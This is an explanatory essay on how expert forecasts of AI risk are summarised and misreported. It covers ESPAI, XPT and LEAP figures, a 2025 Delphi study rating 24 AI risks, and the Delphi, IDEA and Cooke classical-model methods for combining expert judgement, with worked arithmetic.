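Grace and colleagues also report that the middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points. That range can't start above the median of 5%, so it starts between 0% and 5% and ends between 19% and 24%. At least a quarter of the respondents therefore answered 19% or more, which a reader couldn't guess from the median.

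The variant with a 100-year limit has the same median, but its mean is 14.4%. Judging by the medians, the deadline made no difference. Judging by the means, about a ninth of the risk lies more than a century away. Neither conclusion is safe. Different people answered the two versions, and their answers vary so widely (the standard deviations are 23 and 22.2 points) that the standard error of the gap is

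√(23²/1321 + 22.2²/655) ≈ 1.1 points.

The gap itself is 1.8 points. Chance alone would produce one at least that large roughly one time in ten.

The apparent trend also depends on whether answers are summarized by the mean or the median. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. A reporter using the mean could write that AI researchers had become much less worried, and one using the median could write that they hadn't changed their minds. In this case the mean reflected a change that the median didn't, since the share of respondents who gave at least 10% also fell, from 48% to 38%.

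### Showing the spread

The best remedy is to publish the distribution of answers. With five experts, a compiler can print all five answers. With a thousand, the compiler need only give the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, the share who answered zero, and a chart.

The chart's scale can hide disagreement among low estimates. The XPT's superforecasters had a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, but the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. On an ordinary scale, half of the estimates are so close to zero that they appear to agree. A logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the probability by ten, separates them. It can't show zero, so estimates of zero need a separate bar.

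A chart of one outcome doesn't show how each person weighed good outcomes against bad ones. Grace and colleagues therefore drew 800 randomly chosen respondents as thin columns, each showing how that person divided 100% among the five outcomes. Overall, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48.4% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents (0.683 × 0.484) could therefore be described as optimistic in one story and worried in another.

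### When experts repeat one another

Adding more experts to an average helps only if they bring something new. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both start at 50%, collect separate evidence, and arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence shifts the odds to three to one against the event. Together the evidence shifts them to nine to one, so someone who knows all of it should say 10%. If both experts had read the same report, the right answer would still be 25%. Every method of averaging gives 25% in both cases, because it uses only the experts' probabilities and not the evidence behind them.

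A standard formula shows how much shared errors cost. Suppose *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their mean is then 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the errors were independent. The estimates are therefore worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For seven estimates with a correlation of 0.6, this is 7/(1 + 6 × 0.6) = 7/4.6, or about 1.5. Recruiting more people barely helps, since the result can never exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.6, a thousand experts are worth fewer than two.

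ESPAI can still show what AI researchers believe. For that purpose, a thousand randomly chosen respondents are far better than two, even if they all got their opinions from the same source. The formula matters when somebody treats their average as an estimate of the risk itself. The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the correlation between errors about extinction without knowing the truth, though organisers can measure how correlated errors are on questions that have resolved.

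The XPT's list of seven earlier forecasts is a reason to worry about shared errors. Four of the forecasts were 5%, and the others were 10%, 0–10% and 0.05%. Critics argue that the list anchored the AI experts, pulling their answers towards the numbers they had just read, much as examples moved the public's estimates. Most of the forecasts also came from people connected with effective altruism, and 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If the critics are right, treating the experts' 3% as confirmation of the earlier 5% partly counts the same opinion twice.

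The argument is plausible but far from proven. The superforecasters saw the same list and ended up at 0.38%. Perhaps they resist anchors better, as the critics suggest, or perhaps the list had little effect on anyone. ESPAI's respondents gave a median of 5% without such a list. One participant suspected the opposite effect, that people treated the highest published estimates as the "doomer" position and didn't want to go above them. The organisers had no comparison group that forecast without the list, and withholding it from a random half of the participants would have settled much of this.

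### Counting the wrong people

Tegmark's "half of AI researchers" is the best-known case of a wrong denominator. In the 2022 ESPAI, 48% of the 559 people who answered the "extremely bad" question gave that outcome a probability of at least 10%. That is about 268 people, and their share depends on which group a writer uses as the denominator.

| Compared with | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered the question | 559 | 48% |
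| People who took part in the survey | 738 | 36% |
| People invited | 4,271 | 6% |

A critic who writes that "only 6% of AI researchers" hold this view counts more than 3,500 people who did not answer as disagreeing, which is Tegmark's mistake in reverse. As Grace explains, the organisers assigned versions of the extinction question at random that year. Some critics have noted that only 149 of the 738 participants answered the plainest version, as if the others had refused.

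Some coverage of the 2023 round repeated the error of treating respondents as all researchers. Gizmodo reported that roughly 68% of "researchers" thought good outcomes more likely than bad, though 85% of the researchers invited had not responded. Scientific American wrote "half of respondents" about the extinction question, which is accurate and about as short.

People also confuse a probability with a share of people. ESPAI's median of 5% means that the middle respondent saw a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe, not that 5% of experts expect one or that only 5% are worried. 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so a headline about "5% of experts" could understate the number of worried people more than tenfold.

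Even the original papers contain such slips. Grace and colleagues state that up to 51.4% of respondents gave "greater than 10%" on an extinction question, but their chart counts everybody who gave 10% or higher. The chart must be right, because the median on that question was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if more than half of the respondents had gone above 10%. Likewise, the abstract of *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the Harvard audience's median after the talk as 70%, but the audience had chosen from ranges, and 70% is the midpoint of the median range, 60–80%.

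### The 23% that was not a probability

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert on its LEAP panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In this scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The slow scenario got 28%. But the panelists had actually predicted what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario (slow, moderate or rapid) as the best match for reality.

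Critics on an effective altruism forum soon objected. One pointed out that the published result had dropped the words "best match". Panelists could not choose "none of these", so even someone who expected far less than the slow scenario described would be counted as voting for it. A co-author of the report promptly agreed to restore the qualification. The same critic complained that the slow scenario, which had robots loading dishwashers in some homes, was already ambitious and might have raised people's expectations. The co-author disagreed, replying that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

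It took longer to settle whether the 23% was a probability at all. The author at first defended calling it one, because asking people to predict a group's verdict lets the organisers score their answers later, and in 2030 there may be no other agreed way to decide how fast AI has progressed. That is a good reason to ask the question, but the answer still isn't the probability of rapid progress. A second critic worked through the arithmetic and raised the problem with the institute, which had corrected both the report and its forum announcement by early December. According to the new wording, the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario.

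Elections make the difference easy to see. PollyVote, a project that forecasts US presidential elections, converts the share of survey respondents who expect the incumbent party to win, *E*, into that party's share of the two-party vote, *V*:

*V* = 41.4 + 15.9 × *E*.

If every respondent expects the party to win, *E* is 1 and the predicted vote share is 57.3%. Reporting this as a 57% chance of winning would be absurd.

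The same goes for a vote among panelists. LEAP's organisers score this question by squared error, so a panelist does best by predicting the average vote share across the futures they consider possible. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability *p*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share *b* to choose it if it doesn't. The best answer is *a* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*). Three experts could all arrive at 23% with very different beliefs:

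| Expected "rapid" votes if progress is rapid | Expected "rapid" votes if it isn't | Expert's own probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% |

Probably few panelists did this calculation. The question and its scenarios filled more than three pages, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. If others also gave their own probability of rapid progress, the 23% is an average of answers to different questions. The institute could correct its description of the question, but nobody can now determine what the panelists meant.

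The institute's Ezra Karger replied that the criticism was useful but had no large effect on the results, since several pieces of evidence support each of the main findings. His reply is fair for a report with 18 questions, but the criticized figure was the one many readers most wanted and were most likely to repeat without the rest of the report.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a better question of this kind. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. This is a probability, but it is the probability that the panel will agree AGI exists, not that AGI will exist.

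The summary still needs careful reading. Its heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but experts named that year on the assumption that the vote happens at all. Multiplying the medians gives an overall chance by 2050 of roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

If the condition has an 80% chance of being met, the conditional chance must reach 62.5% (0.5/0.8) for the overall chance to reach 50%. Experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it reaches 62.5% around 2057. Reporting the 2050 date without the condition therefore makes the forecast about seven years too early.

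### "The most bullish group"

In February 2026, the institute summarised another LEAP wave, which asked when AI would beat a record set by superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that this word misrepresents superforecasters. The company sells their forecasts and ends the article with an advertisement for one of its services, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI can't replace them. The article's evidence is still worth checking because it quotes the summary and the full report side by side.

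In the full report, forecasters point out that the human record dates from 2024, that many of the questions concern weather, sport or financial data, and that many AI systems get repeated attempts. If 50 systems each had an independent 2% chance of beating the record by luck, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Someone who predicts an early date for this reason expects AI to pass the test soon but may not be impressed when it does.

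The complaint is only partly justified. Just before the "bullish" sentence, the institute wrote that "the significance of that achievement is debated". It left out the reasons, and that superforecasters were among those raising the doubts most explicitly. Good Judgment quotes a few sceptical superforecasters without counting how many agreed with them. It also describes superforecasters as "almost 50% more accurate" than the best AI system on one set of questions, where superforecasters scored 0.40 and the AI scored 0.59 (lower is better). That description fits how much higher the AI's score is, which is 48%, but the superforecasters' score is only 32% lower than the AI's. The institute could have avoided the dispute by writing that superforecasters expected AI to pass the test earliest, and that some of them doubted passing would show better forecasting.

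### A sentence that survives copying

Readers tend to copy one sentence from a report, so that sentence needs to contain the essential details. In its ninth LEAP summary, the Forecasting Research Institute does part of this well by giving the condition, the threshold, the date and the median together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites ESPAI with the exact question, the number of answers, the median and the mean. A full citation would add the response rate and some measure of spread. If a headline has room for only a few words, "half of respondents saw at least a 5% chance" is accurate, as long as the full version follows in the text:

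In autumn 2023, AI Impacts invited 18,459 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Of these, 1,321 answered a randomly assigned question about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no date by which this had to happen. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, and at least a quarter answered 19% or more.

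## The Delphi method: anonymous rounds with feedback

ESPAI's respondents answered alone and only once, so if one misread a question, the mistake stayed in the results. In the Delphi method, experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers.

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank that worked mainly for the Air Force, devised the Delphi method in the early 1950s. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer describe an early trial in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Seven experts took the role of Soviet planners and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, about a week apart, the range was 167 to 360. The experts now largely agreed, but no such attack ever took place, so their estimates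 could not be checked.

A typical Delphi study has five steps:

1. The organisers select a panel by written criteria, with a mix of specialties. This reduces blind spots, since an expert on viruses may know little about neural networks.
2. Each panelist answers privately and gives reasons. In a meeting, people tend to follow whoever speaks first or has the highest status, and private answers prevent this.
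3. The organisers return an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. Panelists can then judge an argument without knowing whether it came from a famous professor or a student, and anyone who misunderstood the question has a chance to notice.
4. Panelists revise their answers or keep them. Nobody loses face by changing an answer that had no name on it.
5. The organisers stop by a rule they fixed in advance, such as three rounds. Without one, they could carry on until they liked the result.

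### 272 experts in three rounds

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study from September to November 2025. To qualify as an expert, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The organisers invited 826 people, drawn from their own database and other participants' recommendations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Another 51 to 109 panelists came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. The exact number depends on whether "completed" means one round or all three.

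Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. Drop-out is a particular danger in a Delphi study because people who feel outnumbered may leave, which makes the remaining panel look more united. The effect here is probably modest. If the fifth who left would have averaged 10% for a risk that the others put at 21.5%, including them would lower the figure to about 19%.

The study covered 24 risks, including toxic content, fraud, weapons, unemployment and AI that pursues its own goals. Panelists rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Measured in deaths, "substantial" meant 1 to 99, "severe" meant up to a million, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million.

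They did this twice, once assuming no new measures against AI risks (business as usual) and once assuming cost-effective ones ("pragmatic mitigations"). Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid anchoring panelists on a particular budget or policy, and accept that panelists may have imagined quite different policies.

In the later rounds, panelists saw charts of the group's answers, other people's comments, and a summary of the comments. Their own earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. An AI model wrote at least some of the summaries. In the one for AI misalignment, which was based on a dozen comments, panelists read that "skepticism dominates" about whether pragmatic mitigations would be enough. A phrase like that could influence people as much as the comments do.

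Saeri and colleagues don't report how far the catastrophe estimates moved between rounds, which is a serious omission in a Delphi study. If the panel's average for a risk rose from 12% to 21% after people read alarming comments, a reader should ask whether the comments contained good arguments. If it fell from 35% to 21%, the worry would be that panelists felt pressure to lower their estimates. The team has put its data online, so someone may be able to calculate the change.

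### The main results

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%: the four at 11% or 12% in the table, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. Two of the figures below, 17% for environmental harm and 7% for false information with mitigations, come from the trade publication PPC Land.

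| Risk | Panelists claiming expertise | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
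| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 7% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the risks is uncertain. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so a slightly different panel might have put 17 or 19 risks above that threshold. The intervals also account only for chance variation in who joined the panel, not for the possibility that the panel leans one way.

All these figures are means, and a few very high answers may be behind some of them. At most 34 people gave an estimate for environmental harm, and the mean would be 17% even if 29 of them said only 6% and the other five said 80%:

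(5 × 80 + 29 × 6) / 34 ≈ 17%.

The study ranks its five "most severe" risks by a different measure, explained in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*. The team numbered the severity levels from 1 to 5 and averaged them, weighting each by the probability the panel gave it. This treats the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to the step from negligible to minor. As a result, false information is in the top five with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, while environmental harm is not, despite a 17% chance.

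Saeri and colleagues set a consensus rule only for their questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% (according to the main text) or 50% (according to the supplement) had to equal the median. They set no such rule for the probabilities of harm, and they report that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely the catastrophic outcomes are, so it would be wrong to call the catastrophe figures a consensus.

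### A panel of worried specialists?

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Having panelists rate only their own specialties could add to the problem. The organisers could have measured this effect by asking each panelist to rate two or three randomly chosen risks outside their expertise and comparing those ratings with the specialists'.

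Many of the panelists are also authors. The paper lists 188 authors, and only five were on the core research team, so as many as two-thirds of the panel could be among the other 183. Authorship is a fair reward for completing three long questionnaires and probably helped to keep people in the study. But those authors also reviewed a paper that calls for urgent action based on their own estimates, and a sceptic might have preferred not to sign it. The author list therefore shouldn't count as 188 independent endorsements of the results.

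### What the panel could count as a catastrophe

The severity scale covers ten areas of harm, from deaths and financial loss to privacy and democratic norms. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told panelists to use the highest level if several types of harm were possible. If each of the ten areas had only a 2% chance of reaching the catastrophic level, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is

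1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%.

An expert could thus arrive at 18% for a risk while thinking it very unlikely to kill a million people.

The financial threshold is particularly easy to reach. The organisers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage a year. But they asked what level of harm will occur "over the next 5 years", and it isn't clear whether annual losses should be added up. If they should, $20 billion a year is enough to reach the threshold. The same box on the scale also lists "economic collapse", although $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year.

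One panelist quoted by PPC Land called the question about harm from inequality and unemployment "severely flawed" because it ignored AI's benefits. The panelist pointed out that if 200 graphic designers who earned $50,000 each lose a year's work, the damage exceeds $1 million (it is actually $10 million), even if everyone else gains. Counted this way, the threshold for catastrophe is two million such people out of work for a year, or 400,000 in each of the five years. That would be very bad for them, but few people would put it in the same category as human extinction.

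Another panelist asked whether to count all the harm that involves AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, who may then miss out on transplants and die. An expert could count all these deaths or compare them with deaths under the most likely alternative test. The panelist raised this after reading two other experts' comments on the same problem, so the feedback did reveal the ambiguity, but panelists could revise only their answers and not the question.

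Commenting on Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the study's forum announcement, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of harm and not only AI. Asking panelists for that all-cause probability would be a useful test of how they read the scale. It would have to be very high, because Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and Hurricane Harvey in 2017 each did more than $100 billion in damage, and COVID-19 killed more than a million people. If panelists gave a low probability, they probably had something much worse than a hurricane in mind when they rated AI.

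### A coherence check

Eighteen risks at 10% or more sounds like a great deal of danger, but how much depends on whether the risks go together. Suppose that 18 risks have a 10% chance each, the other six have 5% each, and all are independent. The chance that at least one catastrophe occurs within five years is then

1 − 0.90^18 × 0.95^6 = 1 − 0.150 × 0.735 ≈ 89%.

At the other extreme, the risks overlap completely, so every catastrophe on the list is also a case of the most likely one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 21.5%, the largest single figure.

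The 24 categories overlap heavily, although the study's supplement describes them as mutually exclusive by design. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the repository behind the categories contains many overlapping entries. Suppose a company rushes out a poorly tested model to beat a rival, regulators fail to stop it, and a terrorist uses it to start a pandemic. This one disaster could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons.

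Even risks that don't overlap may have common causes. Imagine a 20% chance that AI development goes badly in general. If it does, each of the 18 larger risks has a 40% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise each has 2.5%. Every one of them still has an overall chance of

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%.

If the other six risks have half these chances, and all 24 risks are independent within each of the two worlds, at least one catastrophe is almost certain in the bad world and has a 41% chance in the good one. The overall chance is then about 53%. The panel's figures are compatible with overall chances of 22%, 53% and 89%.

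For the scenario with mitigations, the same calculation gives about an 80% chance of at least one catastrophe if the risks are independent, using the published figures for the top five risks and 5% for each of the other 19. If 80% or 89% seems absurd, then either panelists had many of the same disasters in mind or their individual estimates are too high. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't assess the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. They could have asked panelists for that chance directly with one more question, and the answers would have been more useful than several of the 24 separate figures.

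### What the averages can support

Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. They call 10% a "descriptive reference level" and say that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. Their public summary, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is much less cautious. It states that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The paper cites two American dam safety frameworks in support, but unlike this panel, dam engineers have a record of past failures to learn from, as do the aircraft engineers in Harari's comparison.

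The comparison between scenarios is more reliable, because the same people rated both and any general tendency to overestimate would affect both. The panel expected less harm from every risk with mitigations, which is unsurprising because the second scenario is defined by efforts to reduce harm. This result doesn't show which risks are easiest to reduce. Saeri and colleagues point out that higher estimates have more room to fall. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both fall by about ten percentage points, but that is a 44% reduction for the first and a 58% reduction for the second. The estimate for environmental harm falls by only 29%.

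Some press coverage misreported the results. PPC Land called them "calibrated expert beliefs", which contradicts the paper's own caveat. It also named fraud as the panel's most common top concern, but weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts as one of their top three. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) adds that "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". Two of the study's figures are close to one in five. The panel's mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, and 21.6% of experts chose dangerous capabilities as a top-three concern. Neither is the share of experts who think AI could develop such capabilities, which may well be nearly all of them.

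A panel of AI risk specialists, many of them probably more worried than their colleagues, gave most of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing very large harm by late 2030. Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as very large harm.

### More accurate, or only more agreed?

Beard and colleagues want researchers to use Delphi more, and the best argument for this comes from experiments on questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001). Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of answers from people who never interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one, and tied in two. These counts don't measure how large the improvement was, and many of the experiments used students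 answering general-knowledge questions rather than experts facing something new.

In an earlier and much less favourable review, *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991), Fred Woudenberg concluded that the method was no more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements, and that panelists came to agree mainly because of pressure to conform. Anonymity protects panelists from a domineering colleague, but they can still feel pressure to conform when a chart shows that their answers are far from everyone else's.

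Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong (2011) had 227 people answer ten factual questions in face-to-face meetings, Delphi groups, prediction markets or nominal groups (which combine private answers with a structured discussion). They found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the four methods, but the Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of their members' first answers.

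Growing agreement can be mistaken for growing accuracy. Suppose the true answer is 40, and five panelists first say 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90. After seeing the group's median of 30, they say 25, 28, 30, 32 and 40. Their average error falls from 24 to 9, so the organisers can truthfully report that individuals became more accurate on average. But the median is still 30, so the group's answer is as wrong as before.

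The kind of feedback seems to matter. In an experiment that Rowe and Wright published in 1996, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but their changes tended to be better. This counts in favour of the 2025 panel, whose members could read one another's comments. Reading others' reasons can correct a misreading or supply a fact that only one panelist knows. It is much less likely to help when everyone has read the same reports and makes the same mistake. Nobody has tested whether Delphi improves estimates of unprecedented catastrophes.

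### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion to the Delphi method. Experts first research a question on their own and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers without names and leads a discussion of what the question means, what evidence exists and why the answers differ. Afterwards each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. The group doesn't have to agree, so an expert who still says 1% after the discussion, when the others say 20%, keeps that estimate.

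The discussion would have helped with several of the problems in the AI study. A facilitator could have told the panel whether to add up annual losses and whether to compare AI's harms with those of the likely alternative. Any remaining disagreement would more likely have been about AI.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups, asked them to predict 14 physical and biological events on the Great Barrier Reef, and scored the predictions once the outcomes were known. The groups' combined answers almost always beat those of individuals. Feedback and discussion cleared up ambiguous wording and improved the estimates further.

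In a discussion, however, people can recognise a colleague's arguments or voice, so status can again influence their answers, and a facilitator with strong opinions can steer the group without meaning to. Discussion also works only in small groups. To use the protocol with 272 experts, organisers would need perhaps 20 groups, each with a facilitator who explains the questions in the same way. They could at least compare the groups' results. If one group finished at 5% and another at 30% on the same question, the gap might reflect the conversations more than the evidence.

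## Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by tested performance

ESPAI, the XPT, LEAP and the 2025 Delphi study all counted every participant equally, although some experts judge uncertainty much better than others. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, then at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, which tests experts first and gives more weight to those who do well. According to *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), researchers have since used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the long eruption on the island of Montserrat.

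The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Seeds should draw on the same knowledge as the target questions, which are the ones the organisers want answered, but experts should not be able to answer the seeds from memory. For a study of the American steel industry, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) suggests asking what fraction of the country's pig iron Indiana consumed in a given period.

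The method has five steps:

1. For every seed and target question, each expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert should see a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, an even chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest.
2. The organisers check where the true answers to the seeds fall.
3. They give each expert a calibration score for how well the three numbers matched reality, and an information score for how narrow the ranges were.
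4. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and drop anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff.
5. For each target question, they average the remaining experts' probability distributions using these weights.

### The calibration score

The three quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the two middle ones and 5% in the highest. Let *p* stand for these expected shares and *s* for the shares the organisers observe. The relative entropy between them is

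*I* = Σ *s* × ln(*s*/*p*),

summed over the four intervals. It is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

With *N* seeds, the organisers compare 2*N* × *I* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, because three of the four shares determine the last. The calibration score is the p-value, meaning the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly, so a higher score is better.

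Suppose there are ten seeds, and Expert A's true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the four intervals. Then

*I* = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.044.

Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and the calibration score is about 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten seeds, because a perfect score of 1 would require half a true value in each outer interval. Expert B's true values fall 4, 1, 1 and 4 across the four intervals, so *I* is about 1.36, the statistic is 27.3 and the score is about 0.000005. B is badly overconfident, because eight of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have contained nine of them.

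The score falls quickly as misses accumulate. If the misses are evenly split between high and low, an expert whose ranges contain eight of the ten true values scores 0.83. An expert whose ranges contain six scores 0.10, with four the score is 0.002, and with two it is 0.000005.

### The information score and the weights

An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges. The information score rewards narrower ones. For each seed, the organisers find the smallest range that covers all the experts' quantiles and the true value, and extend it by 10% at each end. They then measure how far the expert's distribution is from one spread evenly over that range:

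information = Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*r*),

where *r* is the share of the range that each of the four intervals takes up. The expert's information score is the average over all the seeds.

If the range is 0 to 100 and Expert A gives 20, 40 and 60, the intervals take up 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of the range, and the information is about 0.56. The table adds a third expert, C, and assumes that each expert's intervals take up the same shares of the range on every seed.

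| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Quantiles given | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 20, 40, 60 | 0.56 | 0.461 | 56% |
| B | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 35, 40, 45 | 1.76 | 0.000009 | 0.001% |
| C | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 30, 40, 50 | 1.15 | 0.360 | 44% |

B's ranges are the narrowest, so B's information score is three times A's, but B's calibration score is about 160,000 times lower. If A and B were the only experts, A would have 99.998% of the weight. C does nearly as well as A because C's ranges are half as wide and only slightly less reliable.

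The organisers try several cutoffs. For each one, they score the weighted combination on the seeds as if it were another expert. They keep the cutoff that gives the highest product of calibration and information.

Suppose one target question is how much Americans will report losing to cybercrime in 2031. A's distribution puts a 10% chance on losses above $100 billion, C's puts 30% and B's puts 90%. The weighted answer is

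0.56 × 10% + 0.44 × 30% ≈ 19%,

while equal weights would give 43%.

### Does weighting improve the answers?

Cooke and colleagues report that about three-quarters of 530 experts, in 49 studies since 2006, failed the calibration test, scoring below 0.05. Weighting experts by performance could therefore help, but to be useful it must work on questions that the organisers didn't use to set the weights.

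Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 of these studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when scored on the same seeds used to set the weights. This is weak evidence, because the weights should do well on the seeds they were based on. They then set the weights using 80% of the seeds and scored the result on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still won in 26 of the 33 studies, and later in 42 of the full 49. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided across 49 studies would occur about once in five million times.

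The winner in these comparisons is the combination with the higher product of calibration and information. On questions that hadn't set the weights, the performance-weighted combinations scored lower on calibration, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, but won because their ranges were much narrower. Narrower ranges may be worth the lower calibration for a dam or a food safety rule. They are less attractive for a catastrophe, since the danger lies in outcomes outside most people's ranges, and a government might sensibly prefer the wider ranges that come from equal weights.

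Critics have objected that the method looks good mainly by its own measure. Cooke also co-wrote both of the validation studies above, so evidence on other measures is especially useful. Cooke and colleagues provide some by comparing single best guesses with the truth, which neither score rewards directly. A plain average of the experts' medians, the usual way to combine best guesses, had errors 1.65 times as large as the median of the performance-weighted distribution. Going from 1.65 to 1 is a 39% reduction in error, not the 65% they report. Most of the gain comes from combining the experts' full distributions rather than from the weights, since combining them with equal weights already lowers the ratio to 1.65/1.46, or about 1.13.

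One question from a study of food-borne disease shows why full distributions help. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The answer was 200. A few very high guesses pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

The simulation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) uses another independent measure, a standard score for quantile forecasts. On new questions, performance weights without a cutoff had errors 13% to 19% lower than equal weights. With the optimised cutoff, they did little or no better than equal weights. If real panels behave like the simulated ones, organisers should keep the weights and drop the cutoff, although the cutoff is part of the standard method.

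Other critics removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the combination on the removed question. Robert Clemen did this for 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the test to 40.

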